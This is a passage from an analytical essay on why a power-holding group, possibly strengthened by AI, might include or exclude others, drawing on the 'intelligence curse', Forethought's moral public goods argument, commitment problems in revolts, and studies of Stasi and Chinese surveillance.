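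A group with no property can still offer things that are hard to take by force, mainly willing work and knowledge. AI may make these worth much less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem "the intelligence curse", by analogy with governments that live off oil and so have little reason to invest in their people. Suppose the group's work is worth 12 to the excluder and the price of inclusion is 10, as before. Without machines, shutting the group out forfeits 12, so a settlement is cheaper even if enforcement costs nothing. If machines can do the same work for 2, *G* falls to 2. With the earlier illustrative figure of 1.6 for enforcement and expected damage, exclusion then costs 3.6, which is less than the price of inclusion.

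People can usually find work even when somebody else is better at everything, because the better worker has limited time. Economists might raise this as an objection, but it depends on machines being scarce. If another machine can do a day's work for €1, no employer will pay a person more than €1 for it, but the person may need €20 a day to live. Some work would keep its value because a human does it, such as companionship or live music, but the excluder's own members could do that.

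Sharing power can also expose the excluder to threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless a person who does care pays. An excluder that fears such extortion may prefer the group to stay powerless, even if it would otherwise gain from trading with the group.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published in February 2026, makes a different argument for sharing power widely. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, and less poverty in distant countries is an example. Few of them want it enough to pay for it alone, but they may all be glad to pay if everyone else does.

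In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can use it for a private project, such as running simulations of themselves, or for something they all value, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Each person values a galaxy used for their own project at 1,000 and a galaxy used for the shared good at 1. If everyone acts alone, each gets 1,000. If everyone switches to the shared good, each gets a million, because they value all of it, no matter who provides it. But each person would do best by keeping their own galaxy while the others switched, so they need some way to make people contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and letting a government tax people for the goods they vote for.

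In a second example, there is $100 trillion to spend, and people value private projects 5 billion times as much as shared goods. They also want some basic goods, such as food and shelter.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
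| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

This is a good argument that exclusion could make the future worse, but it gives a selfish excluder little reason to stop. If one of the million people seized all the galaxies for a private project, that person would get a billion, a thousand times more than by cooperating.

Including others benefits those in power only if the others bring resources that those in power can't take. Suppose 900 people hold power and own one galaxy each, while outsiders own another 200 that the 900 can't seize. If the 900 pool their galaxies, each gets a benefit of 900, less than the 1,000 each would get from a private project. If the outsiders add their 200, each gets 1,100, but outsiders with no galaxies would add nothing.

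The result also depends on what people want. If everybody wanted $1 million for themselves and would give the rest to shared goods, a single ruler with $1 billion would give away $999 million, while 1,000 people who split the money equally would give nothing. Forethought accepts that concentrated power may fund more shared goods in cases like this. It also notes that people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to charity, however much good each donation does. If that continues, coordination won't make them give more.

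A more speculative argument might persuade even a sole ruler. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who reason much as he does, his choice is evidence about theirs. By spending on something they all value, he learns that many of them are probably doing the same, and he values the result wherever it happens. This argument, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, works only for someone who treats his own decisions as evidence about others' choices. Even then, he might fund what distant minds value without giving the excluded group any say.

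### Revolt while it is still possible

Suppose the excluder holds wealth worth 100 and is still building its surveillance system. If the excluded group revolted now, it could expect to win 30, the excluder could expect to keep 50, and the fighting would destroy 20. Once the system is complete, the group would win nothing by revolting.

The excluder promises the group 10 if it stays peaceful. The group refuses because nothing will force the excluder to pay once the system is complete. It would refuse a promise of 40 for the same reason, although both sides would prefer a 40-60 split of the wealth to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this commitment problem to explain why wars break out even when both sides would prefer a deal.

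The excluder could avoid a revolt by paying 30 immediately, but not if it can raise only 15 before the system is complete. If the group's expected winnings instead fell by 3 a year for ten years, the excluder could keep the peace by paying 3 a year, because the group would lose only 3 by waiting another year. The total would still be 30, but the excluder would never have to raise it all at once. A sudden breakthrough in AI is therefore more likely to provoke a revolt than slow improvement.

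People may not act in time, though, because they may not notice what is coming and each would still rather someone else took the first risk. Leaving is an easier way to act early, since nobody has to wait for a crowd. About 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and departures rose in the summer of 1961 amid rumours that the border would close. After the Berlin Wall went up, only about 0.1% of the population left each year.

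Advanced AI might also solve the commitment problem. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make contracts ironclad. For example, the two sides could give control of the payments to an AI that neither can retrain. This would work only if the group could check the AI and the excluder could not overpower it later. An excluder that doesn't care about the group has no reason to sign once the danger of revolt has passed, so the group would need to get the contract signed before then.

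Without a contract, the excluder suffers this loss only once. If it loses 50 in a revolt but survives, and exclusion then saves it 10 a year, it recovers the loss in five years. An institution that expects to rule for centuries might consider that loss worth accepting.

### What the Stasi's informers left behind

Surveillance can harm a society long after the danger of revolt has passed. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured the effects of Stasi informers on East Germans after reunification in 1990.

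Places with many informers may have differed from other places to begin with, so a simple comparison would be misleading. East Germany's central government decided nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, and some recruited far more informers than others. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch use this variation by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. To remove purely local reasons for recruiting informers, they also predict each county's number of informers from the rest of its district. They then use a household survey to follow people according to where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

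On average, active informers made up 0.38% of a county's population. One standard deviation more of them, or about 0.14 percentage points, had these effects:

- Trust in strangers was lower by about 0.1 of a standard deviation.
- People were 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote.
- Workers earned about €84 less a month, roughly what they would lose by having 0.6 fewer years of schooling.
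- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed and were 1.6 points less likely to become self-employed.

Interest in politics was already lower just after reunification, but the effects on income and unemployment became clear only by the mid-1990s. This order fits the paper's explanation that the loss of trust led to the economic harm.

The income effect is about €1,000 a year per worker, or €5 billion a year in a country with 5 million workers. This may overstate the national loss, because a business that avoided a heavily watched county could have opened in the next one. The results also depend heavily on the method. Across all counties, those with more informers had slightly more trust, and the relationship reversed only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties across borders and allowed for other differences between them. They checked that industry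 and population were similar on both sides of the borders.

These harms fell on ordinary people and were measured after the ruling party had lost power. A party still in power would have collected less tax from poorer workers. But people who don't trust each other also find it harder to organise, and a ruler may think that worth the lost revenue.

AI could remove part of the harm, because a camera doesn't make people wonder which of their friends is an informer, as East Germans had to. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, argues that digital surveillance is therefore less likely to damage people's trust in each other or in the regime, though it still deters them from taking part in civic life. A survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this. But a survey can't show what decades of digital monitoring would do to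 trust, and China still uses millions of informants alongside its cameras.

### Rules that nobody can break

Even if people trusted each other, constant monitoring might stop a society from discovering that its rules are wrong. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney compare future AI surveillance to speed cameras that enforce every rule. It would notice people littering or jaywalking, identify them and fine them at once. They expect that people would censor themselves and conform, and that dissent and creativity would become rarer.

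Schneier and Penney's main examples of social progress are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. In some countries, both were at first illegal and considered immoral. People came to accept them while they were still illegal, and they were later legalized. Schneier and Penney argue that this required a counterculture that could experiment and show others that morality could change. If surveillance prevents such experiments, they say, "social progress becomes impossible".

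Laws can probably change without anyone breaking them. Court cases, elections and the example of other countries also change laws, and people can argue for legalising something without doing it. But a society that never sees anyone break a rule loses evidence about whether it needs the rule. Those who exclude a group could go a long time without noticing this loss, since the people who excluded gay people mostly didn't think they were missing anything.

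Whether AI would make the problem worse depends on how the excluder uses it. Automatic fines for every small offence would leave people very little room to experiment. A dominant institution with loyal AI enforcers might need to control only weapons and escape, so it could leave people's private lives alone. It could choose to avoid much of the problem this way, but it would no longer have to fear the people who wanted that freedom.

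### How surveillance made consent cheaper in China

Surveillance can also save rulers money. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts with a dictator who can't tell his most determined opponents from people who are only mildly discontented. A protest needs both groups, so he spends money on welfare and public services to keep the moderates at home. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

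He could try to buy off the determined opponents instead, but neither side can credibly commit to the deal. He can stop paying once the threat has gone, and they can take the money and organise a protest anyway.

Xu tested the theory using China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. Its first stage linked population databases to identity checks at places like hotels and railway stations, and added tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, well before the other 280 or so. Counties in these early prefectures then spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than counties in the other prefectures, depending on the statistical method.

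A later stage added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Those counties each arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties. The average county arrested only 0.13 a year, so the number of political prisoners almost doubled.

After the first stage, an early county spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than the comparison would predict, but 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Welfare spending still rose, but more slowly than elsewhere. The savings, including a small and statistically uncertain reduction in education spending, were about 60% larger than the extra security spending. Xu therefore doubts that the counties held down welfare spending only because they needed the money for the police.

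The evidence has some weaknesses. The spending data cover only two years after the early prefectures finished, and lists of political prisoners are incomplete. Xu treats lower harvests in the camera counties as a sign that officials had neglected agriculture, but harvests could also have fallen because counties were turning farmland into suburbs. By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer arresting more activists than the others. They may already have arrested most of the activists, or people may have learned to hide.

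Still, this is the most direct evidence in real government budgets that monitoring lets rulers spend less on winning consent. The first stage used databases and keyword searches, long before modern AI. It also affected people who had never opposed the government, because the government had been giving them better services partly to keep them from joining those who did. So citizens who feel safe because the police are watching somebody else may also lose from surveillance.

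The Chinese and East German findings are compatible, because surveillance can make a society poorer and less trusting while saving its rulers money. An excluder that looks only at its own budget will count the savings and overlook the harm to society.

### Reasons that do not depend on leverage

An excluder may also care about the people it could exclude. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that many groups won better treatment through their own persuasion, protests and strikes. Chickens can't do any of these. People kill about 200 million of them a day, and if chickens can suffer, as they seem to, this may be a moral catastrophe. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain about servitude. The treatment of such beings can be wrong only if groups without leverage also deserve consideration.

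Advanced AI could make it very cheap to act on such concern. If the excluder became a thousand times richer through AI, 0.1% of its new wealth would equal everything it owns today. But greater wealth doesn't reliably make people more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

The excluder may also doubt its own values. Many societies were confident that slavery was acceptable, and today's rulers could be making an equally serious mistake. Suppose one person in 1,000 would see the mistake and care enough to press for change. A ruling group of 10 people has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 5,000 has a better than 99% chance. Sharing power with more people makes it more likely that someone with influence will object.

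The excluder could ask an AI for moral advice instead. But Forethought notes that politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and an AI designed to suit its owner may also share its owner's outlook. This reason also applies only to an excluder that wants to know whether it is wrong. Forethought suspects that most people have little interest in an open-ended inquiry that could overturn their values.

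Unlike the strategic reasons, moral concern and doubt about one's values don't depend on what the group can do for the excluder or to it. The strategic reasons disappear when machines replace the group's work and stop its revolts. A moral reason depends on what the group's members are owed or how they fare, so weakening the group doesn't reduce it, and may strengthen it because the members then have no other protection.

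But a moral reason restrains only people who accept it, so the group would be as exposed as Hume's powerless creatures. Even if a generous ruler gave an excluded group a good life, a less generous successor could take it away. The group would be safer if the first ruler gave its members a share of power that a successor couldn't revoke. A loyal AI might be able to enforce that arrangement for a very long time if the ruler also gave up the power to change the AI's orders.
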